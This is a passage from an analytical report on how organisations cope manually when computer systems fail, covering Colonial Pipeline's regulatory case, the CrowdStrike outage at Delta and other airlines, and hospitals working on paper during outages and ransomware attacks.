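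The backlog formula suggests that Colonial was roughly five days of deliveries behind when it restarted, based on manual capacity of about 9% and an outage of about five and a half days. Argus Media gives the system's capacity as 2.5 million barrels a day, and S&P Global's figures for Lines 1 and 2 add up to 2.66 million. Normal deliveries were about 2.4 million, so Colonial had only 5% to 12% to spare for catching up, and delivering all the missed fuel would have taken roughly 40 to 100 days. These figures are approximate, and the true spare capacity could be smaller.

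Much of the missing fuel never had to travel through the pipeline. Some drivers stayed at home, and trucks and ships provided a fallback that Colonial did not own, carrying part of the supply. Regulators made this easier. S&P Global's *Colonial Pipeline making 'progress' on system restart, working to curb fuel shortages* (2021) reported that the Transportation Department allowed overweight fuel trucks on highways along Colonial's route, and that the Environmental Protection Agency let 12 states and the District of Columbia sell gasoline that did not meet the usual specifications.

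Panic buying made the shortage worse. According to S&P Global (2021), around half or more of the gas stations in North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia ran out. Argus Media noted that gasoline stocks in the region had been within their normal seasonal range just before the shutdown, but the head of a fuel retailers' association said that some members had sold several days' supply in a few hours. Blount mentioned people filling garbage bags with gasoline. A modest increase in deliveries might not have kept the pumps open once drivers had started to hoard, though an earlier increase might have calmed them.

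### The regulator's case

In May 2022 the federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) proposed penalties of $986,400 against Colonial for several alleged violations of the agency's control-room rules. Its inspectors had examined the company's procedures in 2020, before the attack. The allegation that Colonial had failed to prepare properly for manual operation drew the most attention.

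The rule, 49 C.F.R. § 195.446(c)(3), requires an operator to test and verify an internal communication plan that provides adequate means to operate the pipeline manually and safely, at least once each calendar year and with no more than 15 months between tests. It covers communication and does not specify what share of the pipeline a company must be able to run by hand, how soon manual operation must begin, or how long it must last.

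PHMSA's guidance further eased the duty for operators that did not intend to run their pipelines manually. They needed to plan only for a controlled shutdown, which means bringing the line safely to a stop and leaving it there. Colonial's plan from before the attack stated that the company had no specific communication plan for manual operation. Whether that broke the rule therefore depended largely on whether Colonial intended to run its pipeline manually.

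According to the case file, about 1% of Colonial's controlled shutdowns led to manual operation, and the company carried out three manual restarts between 2017 and 2022. If both figures describe the same events, Colonial made around 300 controlled shutdowns in those years and almost always waited for its control system to return. Colonial could reasonably say that shutdown was its normal response and that it had planned for it. But three manual restarts are hard to reconcile with never intending to operate manually, and staff who do so only once every year or two need a written and tested plan more than staff who do it every week.

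PHMSA also argued that the missing plan worsened the fuel shortage of May 2021 and its effects on the public. It said Colonial had improvised when considering a manual restart, which created risks for the pipeline and the potential for further delay. Colonial answered that it had resumed some deliveries within two days and begun a full restart on 12 May.

Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that advises energy companies, sided with Colonial in its commentary *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. It noted that the government had only non-binding cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines at the time of the attack, and that PHMSA had still not said how prepared it expected operators to be to run pipelines manually after a cyberattack. The firm read the agency as assuming that Colonial should have been ready to run its pipeline manually all the way from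 Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to Linden, New Jersey. It also doubted that pushing operators to run pipelines manually would improve safety.

Colonial is right that a rule about a communication plan is a weak basis for such a demand. To run the main lines manually, it would have needed enough trained people at the pump stations as well as a way to reach every station by telephone. PHMSA has a better argument about the laterals and Line 4, which Colonial did run by hand. A tested plan might have got those lines moving on the first day instead of the second or third.

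Even so, the gain would have been modest. If two more days of manual deliveries had matched the 41 million gallons that Colonial delivered by 11 May, they would have added less than half a normal day's supply, and only if the tanks along the route had held enough fuel. The extra fuel might have helped a particular town or discouraged some drivers from hoarding, but it would not have prevented a shortage caused by the closure of Lines 1 and 2.

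Colonial and PHMSA settled in 2023. The company agreed to pay $948,400, almost all of the original amount, without admitting a violation. According to the settlement, the attack had no bearing on the violation. The case began with an inspection in 2020, before the attack, and a plan can fall short of the rule even if no one ever needs it. The payment therefore does not establish PHMSA's most serious claim, that poor preparation prolonged the shortage, and no court or hearing officer ruled on that claim.

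The rule still requires Colonial and the other operators it covers to test their communication plans every year. The test can show whether the control room can reach a technician at each station and whether the technician knows what to do next. Colonial could pass it every year and still have too few experienced people to run Line 1 by hand.

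## The CrowdStrike outage at the airlines, 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at American, United and Delta, the three largest US airlines. There was no attacker, and CrowdStrike had a corrected version ready in little more than an hour. American was close to normal the next day, United after three days and Delta after six. Delta had enough pilots and flight attendants throughout, but its software could no longer track them, and staff could not assign crews by hand fast enough to run the schedule.

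### How one file crashed the computers

CrowdStrike's customers install its security program, Falcon, to detect attacks. Between new versions, the company sends out small configuration files that describe more kinds of attack to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one of these files, Channel File 291, and to a mistake that had been in the program since February.

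That month CrowdStrike gave Falcon a new way to spot misuse of the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The feature's definition listed 21 values to check, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because the early files, and the ones CrowdStrike used for testing, accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon never had to look there. The 19 July file required a particular value there. CrowdStrike's checking software passed the file because it was also written on the assumption that all 21 values would be present.

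On each computer, Falcon then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which took it into invalid memory. When an ordinary program does this, Windows closes it and keeps running. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole machine. Falcon also loads early during start-up, to catch malware that does the same, so a computer that restarted read the same file and crashed again.

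A *rollback*, a return to an earlier version that is known to work, did not end the outage as it normally would have. Reason Foundation's *Airlines should learn from CrowdStrike outage* explains that the corrected file protected computers that had not yet received the bad one, but the affected machines could not download it because they could not start.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that less than 1% of all Windows computers crashed. It attributed the scale of the disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity with businesses that run critical services, such as hospitals and airlines. Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working. A customer whose main and backup servers both ran Windows and Falcon could lose them together, a common-mode failure like the one at Maersk. Delta was exposed in this way. It said 60% of its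 most important applications, including backup systems, depended on Windows.

CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages. A trial on a few computers would very probably have exposed the fault, since it appeared under ordinary conditions. CrowdStrike now tries each new file on a small group of machines before sending it more widely, and customers can choose when to accept it.

### Repairing the machines one at a time

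The repair was simple. According to GeekWire, a technician had to start the computer in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows that runs without most added software, and delete the faulty file. But the technician had to be at the machine, and an airline's machines are spread across check-in desks, gates, offices and data centres.

Encrypted disks could add another step. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, may require a long recovery key, unique to each machine, before it opens a disk in safe mode. A technician at an airport gate would need a colleague to look up the key. If the keys were on a server that had also crashed, staff had to repair that server first. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* pointed to a possible workaround.

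United had to restore more than 26,000 computers and other devices, one at a time, at 365 airports, an average of 71 per airport. Assuming 15 minutes per device, a single technician would need about 18 hours without a break to finish an average airport, and a large hub would have far more devices. The number of technicians therefore mattered more than their skill. Delta said it had to physically reset 40,000 servers.

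Organisations that had set up their networks to let computers load a small operating system from a server before Windows starts could repair machines in groups, which was faster. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to customers and published repair scripts. By 29 July, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows machines online as before the update. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the repair was practically complete.

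### Three airlines with the same fault

American, United and Delta all stopped departures on the morning of 19 July, while flights already in the air continued to their destinations. The airlines' recoveries then differed. The figures below come from Reason Foundation's commentary and three other accounts: Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder*, Webster's *Southwest's crisis 2 years ago should have been a warning to Delta* (2024), and Rogelberg's *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* (2024).

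| Airline | Flights cancelled | Share of flights cancelled that weekend | Close to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | More than 450 in two days | 5% | 20 July |
| United | 1,400 to 1,500 | 12% | 22 July |
| Delta | About 7,000 in five days | 30% | 25 July |

Delta's heavier repair job explains part of the difference. The airline said it had more machines to reset than any competitor, although American has not published a comparable number. But Delta kept cancelling flights after most of its systems were back, so repair cannot be the whole explanation. On Monday 22 July it cancelled 1,160 flights, almost 30% of that day's operations, while American, United and JetBlue together cancelled fewer than 200. Delta's chief information officer, Rahul Samant, told employees in a video message that everything was running except one critical system.

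An airline's crew-tracking software matches crews to flights. It records where each pilot and flight attendant is, which aircraft they are qualified to work on, how long they have been on duty and their next assignment. Delta said on the Monday that its crews were "fully staffed" but that its crew-tracking system was taking the most time and manual support to synchronise with its other systems. Kathleen Bangs, a former airline pilot who spoke for the flight-tracking company FlightAware, told Webster that Delta pilots had described being in position and ready to fly, but either could not get into the scheduling system or found that it did not recognise them.

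American's chief executive, Robert Isom, credited his airline's quick recovery partly to crew-tracking technology and early action. He spoke only in general terms on a call with investors, and American declined to give Travel Weekly details. His explanation is plausible because it matches what Delta said about its own failure. But the comparison between the three airlines is weaker than the one between Maersk's two Rotterdam terminals, because the airlines differed in much more than their crew software. Daniel Stecher, who works for a company that sells such software, told Travel Weekly that the result could have depended on who was on shift that night.

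Analysts at Bernstein Research, whose note Rogelberg describes, offered another explanation. About a fifth of Delta's flights pass through Atlanta, a larger share than most airlines send through a single hub, so the disruption was concentrated there. Delta's aircraft also carry more passengers on average and come in more types, which makes it harder to move people between flights. These factors help explain why so many passengers were stranded, but they explain less well why pilots who were ready to fly had no flights. The variety of aircraft may have contributed to that too, since pilots can fly only the types for which they are qualified.

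Recovery was harder still because it was Delta's busiest weekend of the summer, and customers had booked more than 90% of the seats. At that level of booking, the passengers from one full day of cancelled flights would need at least nine days of empty seats on later flights. Delta offered to reimburse passengers who bought tickets on other airlines, and JetBlue later raised its revenue forecast partly because it had carried customers whose flights other airlines had cancelled.

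### Why crews are hard to match by hand

Paper worked for some jobs during the outage, such as boarding passes, which staff at some airlines wrote by hand. A boarding pass needs a name, a flight and a seat, which an agent can check against a printed list. A mistake affects one or two passengers, and adding agents increases the number of passes written in proportion.

Crew assignments depend on each other, so extra people help much less. Suppose an airline has three flights from one airport and three crews qualified for all of them. The Boston flight needs three hours of duty, the Denver flight five and the Seattle flight seven. Each crew has a legal limit on its working day.

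| Crew | Duty hours left on schedule | Flight | Duty hours left after a two-hour delay | New flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Seattle (7) | 6 | Denver (5) |
| B | 6 | Denver (5) | 4 | Boston (3) |
| C | 4 | Boston (3) | 2 | None |

There are six ways to assign the three crews, and only one is legal. If all three crews then wait at the airport for two hours, the wait counts as duty, and none has enough time left to fly to Seattle. That flight is cancelled, and the other two can leave only if both change crews. The aircraft will also be missing from Seattle the next morning, when another crew is waiting to fly it.

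Three crews can be assigned to three flights in six ways, but ten crews can be assigned to ten flights in 3,628,800 ways. The rules immediately eliminate most of these, so an experienced scheduler with good records can manage the job for a single airport. A large airline has to assign pilots and flight attendants separately, at many airports and for several days ahead, while delays keep changing which assignments will work.

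Unlike the scheduler in the example, Delta's schedulers often did not know where each crew was or how many hours it had left. If crew A is actually stuck in Detroit, the revised plan fails at the gate, and the Denver flight has no crew either. Checking by telephone takes time, and the crews' remaining hours run down meanwhile.

A rough model shows how this can get out of control. Let each disrupted flight disrupt *r* later flights on average before schedulers can contain the damage. If *r* is below 1, *N* initial disruptions grow to a total of

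**N / (1 − *r*)**

A hundred disrupted flights become 200 if *r* is 0.5 and 1,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the disruption keeps spreading until the airline cancels enough flights to stop it. Spare crews and quick decisions lower *r*, while missing information raises it. Isom's point about acting early makes sense because an airline that keeps *r* at 0.5 may need to reassign crews for an afternoon, but loses most of a day's schedule if it lets *r* reach 0.9.

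Southwest Airlines' crew scheduling had already failed without a computer crash in December 2022, when a winter storm forced airlines across the United States to cancel flights. The others recovered within days, but Southwest canceled nearly 17,000 flights over 15 days, according to ABC News' *US is investigating Delta's flight cancellations and faltering response to global tech*. In terms of the backlog formula, its scheduling system had no spare capacity. Bangs said the outdated system fell so far behind that it could never process past changes while also planning crews for that day and the next.

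Weather caused Southwest's earlier disruption, so the comparison suggests that Delta's worst problem was the number of changes its crew system had to handle, regardless of their cause. Southwest agreed to a $140 million settlement with the Transportation Department and invested in its systems. On the Monday after the CrowdStrike update, Southwest cancelled less than 1% of its flights. A spokesperson credited new backup systems, although the airline may also have been less exposed to the faulty file.

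### The dispute over Delta's losses

Delta estimated that the outage disrupted 1.3 million customers and cost it $500 million. Gizmodo breaks the cost down into $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel. In October 2024 the airline sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had released the update with hardly any testing, without a staged rollout and without Delta's consent. CrowdStrike's own analysis supports part of this. In it, the company described extensive testing of the feature, but no test that put a specific value in the 21st input field, and accepted that each new file should be released in stages.

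CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta for its slow recovery. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, said that Delta had largely ignored offers of help, while Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that CrowdStrike had not offered any. Even if CrowdStrike did offer help, it is unclear how much it would have sped up the recovery. CrowdStrike's engineers knew how to get Falcon and Windows running again, but the longest delay came from a crew system that another company maintained.

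In a letter of 6 August 2024, Microsoft's lawyer wrote that Delta, unlike its competitors, "apparently has not modernized its IT infrastructure". A Delta executive had said in 2023 that the IT company Kyndryl serviced the crew-tracking system, which suggests that Microsoft was not to blame for the system's condition. Delta replied to CrowdStrike that its update had still caused the failure, because the disruption had sent a massive amount of incomplete data to the crew-tracking system.

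The Bernstein analysts found no sign that Delta had neglected technology. Its capital spending on everything except aircraft was about 2.25% of revenue in 2023, against an industry average of 2%. But that total does not show how much went to crew tracking. Bob Mann, an airline consultant, told Travel Weekly that crew-tracking systems are among the oldest and most limiting that airlines have, and that replacing them is risky while thousands of flights a day depend on them. Delta could therefore have spent generously on IT and still had an inadequate crew-tracking system.

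The two sides' main claims are compatible. CrowdStrike's mistake stopped Delta's computers, and Delta's crew system then turned the stoppage into five days of widespread cancellations. Comparing Delta with United gives a crude estimate of each side's share of the damage. If Delta had cancelled 12% of its flights that weekend, as United did, instead of 30%, it would have avoided three-fifths of its cancellations. This probably overstates Delta's share, since it had more machines to repair and a more concentrated network than United.

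The court has not yet reached that question. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrower fraud claim, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She noted Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. She dismissed other fraud claims, which Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta* describes as the most serious ones. That description is hard to accept, since the gross negligence claim survived. In Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, Carlinsky predicted that the contract would limit any damages to less than $10 million. Courts often refuse to apply such limits to gross negligence, so most of the money may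 depend on that claim. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta. In its quarterly report of June 2026, CrowdStrike said both sides were still gathering evidence in Delta's case.

Passengers have had less success against CrowdStrike. A federal court in Texas dismissed their suit in June 2025 because federal law on airline services overrides state-law claims of this kind, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) listed the suit as pending the following month, but CrowdStrike's report is the better source because it gives the date of the ruling. The newspaper also reported that passengers' suits against Delta were continuing.

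The Transportation Department decided in November 2025 to close its investigation of Delta without a penalty, but the public learned of the decision only in June 2026, according to *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike* (Shepardson, 2026). The department said that passengers had received prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage and disabilities. It announced no finding about the crew-tracking system.

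## Hospitals working on paper

The faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted Delta also crashed computers in hospitals, which had to keep treating patients while the computers were down. Hospitals prepare for such outages with *downtime procedures*, written rules for working while their electronic records are unavailable. Many hospitals recovered from the July 2024 outage within hours, but ransomware attacks have kept others on paper for weeks. A study of ransomware attacks on US hospitals found that patients already in hospital when an attack began were more than a third more likely to die there.

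### What paper has to replace

*Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 96% of US hospitals had electronic health records by 2015, up from 72% in 2011. A doctor who orders a drug through these systems gets prompts for the dose and timing, and a warning if the drug conflicts with the patient's allergies or other medicines. The software sends the order to the pharmacy and shows the nurse when each dose is due. It also sends test requests to the laboratory and returns the results. During an outage, staff have to replace each of these functions separately.

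| Function | Usual substitute during downtime |
|---|---|
| Prompting for dose and timing | Paper order forms and printed drug references |
| Checking allergies and drug conflicts | A doctor or pharmacist checks by hand |
| Sending orders | Fax, telephone or a person carrying the form |
| Recording doses given | Handwritten chart |
| Returning test results | Direct contact for urgent results, fax or hand delivery for the rest |
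| Showing the patient's history | An offline copy, if there is one, or questions to the patient |

*Patient Safety Guidance for Electronic Health Record Downtime* (2017), from AMC PSO, a safety organisation linked to Harvard's teaching hospitals, suggests that each ward keep a "downtime cart" of forms, labels, wristbands and reference materials. It recommends holding drills on different shifts and at weekends, and having long-serving staff who remember paper charts mentor the rest. It also warns that one patient may have two sets of orders while some staff are still logged in and others have moved to paper.

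The guidance notes that the number of pharmacy transactions far exceeds what staff can process manually and that licensing rules limit the use of outside help, so a well-stocked cart is not enough.

### One drug order and one blood test

On paper, the doctor writes out the drug, dose and timing without being prompted for missing details. Someone faxes or carries the form to the pharmacy, where a pharmacist reads the handwriting and checks the order against whatever printed information is available. A nurse copies the order onto the patient's chart, gives the drug and writes down the time. Each step can introduce an error, and the electronic system removes the need for copying.

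Copying causes many errors even where staff do it every day. The review *Processing medical data* describes handwritten prescribing in Swiss university hospitals, where researchers found 56 transcription errors and 39 prescribing errors. They rated 2% of the handwriting as good and 52% as bad.

Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *A review of prescribing & administration errors*, examined an unplanned outage in intensive care at King's College Hospital in London. They compared the paper drug charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy record. Pharmacists had double-checked the charts inconsistently because of the timing of the outage.

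A nurse's account in the AMC PSO guidance shows how such an error can reach a patient. A patient with a blood clot was taking a drug at home that strengthens the effect of Coumadin, a blood thinner. A clinician ordered Coumadin during an outage, and the usual warning did not appear. Laboratory results also came back later than normal, and the patient developed internal bleeding.

Larsen and colleagues followed laboratory work at a 300-bed hospital after a ransomware attack in 2016. All its systems were down for about 48 hours, and some for another 48. Laboratory staff gave each sample a downtime number, ran the analysers disconnected from the network, and copied order details and results by hand. They then read every printed report to find dangerous results, told doctors about those directly, and delivered the rest in batches by fax or on foot.

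The study reports that the time between a sample's arrival and the end of testing rose by an average of 20 minutes, or 62%. The 62% appears to cover only the 11 types of test that slowed down. Including the four that became faster lowers the average to about 39%, although each of those four had only 7 to 21 samples from the outage. Troponin, a test for heart attacks, took twice as long as usual.

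Doctors probably waited longer than these figures, which exclude the time to review and deliver results. The downtime procedure required staff to write down when they reported each result, but they rarely did. The laboratory had held some drills for computer outages, but the emergency department had never held a comprehensive one.

Returning to the electronic system can also cause errors. AMC PSO advises hospitals to assume that, after a switch in either direction, staff will be unsure which drug orders the pharmacy received and filled and which doses patients were given. A nurse who relies on the restored electronic record might repeat a dose that a colleague recorded only on paper. Recovery therefore includes reconciling each patient's paper and electronic records, as well as entering the paper records into the system.

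### The CrowdStrike outage, measured from outside

On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston cancelled all non-urgent surgery, procedures and visits. *Doctors revert to pen and paper after CrowdStrike’s outage hits hospitals* (Mathews, 2024) also reported cancellations at Cone Health in North Carolina and delays at the testing company Labcorp. Emergency rooms mostly stayed open. Rian Kabir, a trainee psychiatrist in Louisville, found every computer in his clinic down and could not look up his patients' medicines.

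No US body monitors hospital computer systems nationally, but a research team in San Diego was already scanning hospital networks to detect ransomware attacks. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used those scans to estimate how far the outage had spread among hospitals that use Epic's records software. Every three hours, they tested whether the hospitals' internet addresses answered and looked for unusually large drops in the number that did. They tested the connections through which outside programs request patient data about as often.

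Researchers detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. They examined 1,098 affected services and judged 239, about 22%, to be patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and reading health records. Another 169 supported operations such as staff scheduling. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to patient care or could not be identified, and some were donation pages or software still in testing.

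The paper states that most services (321, or 58.1%) recovered within six hours. But 321 is 58.1% of the 553 hospitals where address scans found a disruption, not of the 1,098 services, so the figure most likely counts hospitals. By the same reading, 43 hospitals took more than 48 hours to recover. These times are approximate because the scans were three hours apart.

Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reported that CrowdStrike called the analysis "junk science" because the researchers had not checked with the hospitals whether their systems ran Windows or CrowdStrike's software, or whether the systems were really down.

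The objection is fair for any single hospital, but it does not explain why failures rose so sharply on the day of the update. Connections for patient data failed an average of 6 times a day in the two weeks before the update and 128 times on the day itself. A few of those 128 failures probably had other causes, but the update is by far the most likely explanation for the rest. Tully and colleagues do not report a similar daily comparison for the address scans, which identified most of the 759 hospitals, so the total is less certain than the conclusion that the update had a large effect.

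The scans also cannot show what happened on the wards. A server may stop answering outside requests while doctors in the hospital can still use it, or it may keep answering while bedside computers are down. The second happened at ECU Health, a system of nine hospitals in North Carolina. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) counted 8,647 crashes there, affecting about 60% of its devices. The records system stayed up, partly because the update arrived at night, when few of its servers were in use.

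Most of ECU Health's machines recovered after a restart, and technicians repaired 729 by hand. The organisation had given clinical staff mobile phones in the preceding months, and many of these kept working. Nurses could use them to keep giving medicines when nearby computers were down. Dennis and colleagues were describing their own employer's response, so their account may be generous. Still, the phones were a better fallback than paper because staff kept access to the electronic record.

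### What Mass General Brigham changed

The CrowdStrike update crashed 45,000 computers at Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts and the parent of Brigham and Women's, and staff turned to paper. In Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*, Paul Biddinger, the system's chief preparedness and continuity officer, gave a "guesstimate" that perhaps half the workforce "has never really worked on paper".

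Kabir, the trainee in Louisville, had the impression that most people had worked on paper at least once or twice. He had done so himself a year earlier, when a cyberattack hit the hospital where he then worked. He and Biddinger were talking about different workforces. Even if they had been talking about the same one, both could be right, because a shift or two on paper during an earlier outage is not much practice.

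Mass General Brigham has since redesigned its paper order forms, replacing a blank space with small boxes for the drug, dose, concentration, time and hold parameters (the conditions for withholding a dose). The boxes stand in for the prompts that clinicians are used to seeing on screen, but they can't check an order as the software does, so a doctor can still write a dose ten times too high.

The hospital system has also changed how it delivers test results during an outage. Laboratory technicians used to telephone each doctor, but hospitals run thousands of tests a day, and Biddinger said that person-to-person contact "can't keep up". If a hospital had 3,000 results a day and each call took two minutes, the calls would take 100 hours of staff time. Staff now try to put every result on paper, and runners carry the sheets around the hospital.

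Each clinical area has a business continuity computer, which regularly saves copies of medical records and standard sets of instructions, such as those for a patient in labour. Staff can read these copies when the network is down, and Mass General Brigham now trains them to do so. The copies are only as recent as the last download, and the computers would be useless if the fault that stopped the network also crashed them. The organisation now tests updates more strictly before installing them, to make another such fault less likely.

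A hospital can also keep a separate program for placing orders. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes one that staff used during 90 minutes of planned maintenance. Orders took just under 19 minutes on average to complete. But the maintenance began at 2 a.m., and staff placed only 22 orders in a hospital with 1,936 inpatients, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the program would work on a busy weekday.

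### Weeks on paper after a cyberattack

Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago was offline for weeks after a cyberattack in early 2024, according to Mathews. Dennis and colleagues put the average downtime after a successful attack on a hospital at more than 24 days. Such attacks can also remove the offline copies of records that downtime plans rely on. Larsen and colleagues note that hospitals typically assume they will still have a read-only copy and often do not plan for losing everything.

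The widest collection of evidence is *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 59 studies from 13 countries. It reports 132 harms from the studies and another 184 from Reddit posts. In some hospitals, doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. After one attack, the rate of pressure ulcers among patients with hip fractures rose from 2.1% to 3.1%.

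The total of 316 reported by Straw and colleagues includes disruptions that clinicians considered a risk to safety, so it is not a count of injured patients. Most of the studies were qualitative, and their results were too different to combine into one estimate. The review therefore provides better evidence of how patients come to harm than of how often it happens.

The strongest evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which uses claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier draft under the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes a database of 74 ransomware attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

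The researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when an attack was discovered, since a hospital under attack may change which patients it admits. These patients tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home, because longer stays are more likely to include any given date. To allow for this, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals not under attack and subtracted the difference. One set of these hospitals was in the same state but outside the local market, and the other was attacked later.

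Neprash and colleagues found that an attack raised the in-hospital death rate by 1.27 percentage points against an average of 3.74% with one comparison group, and by 1.40 points against 3.64% with the other. These are increases of 34% and 38%, or about 13 or 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points for the lower estimate, based on its published standard error. Leaving out two very large attacks reduces the lower estimate to 1.15 points and makes it less certain.

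The draft found no increase in readmissions or in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Perhaps some patients died in hospital who would otherwise have died soon after leaving, or the effect was too small to detect in the data. The rise in hospital deaths is still good evidence of harm, because the timing of attacks is close to random from a patient's point of view.

Hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The attacked hospitals thus kept about four-fifths of their normal volume, far more than Colonial Pipeline did. But many attacks caused little disruption, so a hospital that loses every system probably keeps less of its volume. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the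 NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found only about 6% fewer admissions at infected hospitals in England during that 2017 attack.

Neighbouring hospitals provide part of the fallback. According to the draft, they took in nearly all the emergency patients that attacked hospitals lost. Neprash and colleagues found no clear increase in deaths among patients already staying at the neighbouring hospitals. But Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near one attack, where the share of patients who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Such arrests are rare, so a few deaths can change that share greatly, and even a large effect on these patients might not show in the death rate for all patients.

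Another study in the review compared trauma patients in years with and without a ransomware attack and found no difference in deaths or length of stay. Yearly figures could easily hide a short-lived effect. If an attack raised deaths by a third for four weeks, the rate for the whole year would rise by less than 3%.

Outages also make errors harder to count. AMC PSO describes an eight-hour outage that disabled a hospital's system for reporting safety incidents, and the hospital had no paper version. Managers learned only three days later that a patient had received the wrong drug and needed treatment as a result. Straw and colleagues believe that, because of such gaps, the published evidence understates the harm from cyberattacks.

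### Lost software or lost practice

None of these studies can separate the harm caused by losing the software from the harm caused by staff being out of practice on paper. Hospitals need to know the difference because drills can rebuild staff's paper skills but can't help when nobody can open a scan or run a radiotherapy machine.

Some evidence suggests that lack of practice makes working on paper harder. Straw and colleagues cite a study in which trainee doctors who had learned entirely on digital systems struggled with paper. Younger nurses wrote on Reddit that older colleagues found the change easier, and some Romanian doctors had said much the same about their own return to paper. In a set of slides, Ratwani, a co-author of the laboratory study, listed deskilling among the problems of downtime and gave trainees' dose calculations as an example. These accounts make a loss of skill plausible,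 but they do not measure how many patients it harms.

Hospitals that always use paper can be used to estimate the effect of missing software separately from the effect of lost practice. In *Medication errors in emergency departments*, Vaidotas, Yokota and colleagues (2019) compared four departments of one Brazilian organisation over a year. The two with electronic records had 88 medication errors per million opportunities, and the two with handwritten records had 164. Staff in the handwritten departments used paper every day, so lack of practice cannot explain the difference. However, the departments may have differed in their patients or in how carefully they reported errors.

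Let *E* be the error rate with electronic records, *P* the rate on paper with practised staff, and *U* the rate on paper with unpractised staff. The total increase during an outage is

**U − E = (P − E) + (U − P)**

In the Brazilian figures, *P* − *E*, the effect of missing software, is 76 errors per million opportunities. Outage studies are meant to measure *U* − *E*, but none used the Brazilian measure in comparable departments, so subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless. The London study, for example, counted errors per patient during a single outage.

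Even a reliable value for *U* − *P* would reflect more than practice with paper. A hospital that has always used paper has filing clerks, current forms and a chart for each patient, while one that has just lost its software may have none of these. Permanent paper systems had gaps too. A senior doctor in *No paper, but the same routines*, a study of two Norwegian hospitals, estimated that staff working at night had found the paper record only 80–90% of the time.

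The bleeding patient in the AMC PSO account shows why individual cases do not settle whether harm during an outage comes from losing the software or from losing manual practice. The warning was missing because the software was down. But a clinician used to working without warnings might have looked up the drug in a printed reference, so the bleed could also be attributed to lost practice.

Researchers could learn more by comparing hospitals whose staff differ in their experience of paper. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* followed three Swedish emergency departments whose staff still wrote vital signs and urgent prescriptions on a paper sheet every day. All three used the same routine, so the study had no unpractised department for comparison. A hospital could make the comparison during a drill by giving the same invented patients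 to staff with and without experience of paper and counting each group's errors.

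## Manual modes that worked: Ukraine's grid, Norsk Hydro and UK air traffic control

In three cases, people carried on by hand after a system failed, and at least rough figures exist for how much they managed. Ukrainian crews restored power to about 225,000 customers within six hours of a cyberattack in December 2015. After a ransomware attack in March 2019, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro kept four of its five business areas at or near normal output and the fifth at about half. When automatic processing of flight plans stopped in the UK in August 2023, staff entered plans by hand at about 15% of the usual rate. Flying remained safe, but airlines cancelled about 1,500 flights that day.

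### Ukraine's power companies, December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at Ukrainian power companies watched their cursors move by themselves as attackers opened circuit breakers at one substation after another, cutting off the current. The attackers had stolen passwords well in advance, and they struck three regional distribution companies within half an hour of each other.

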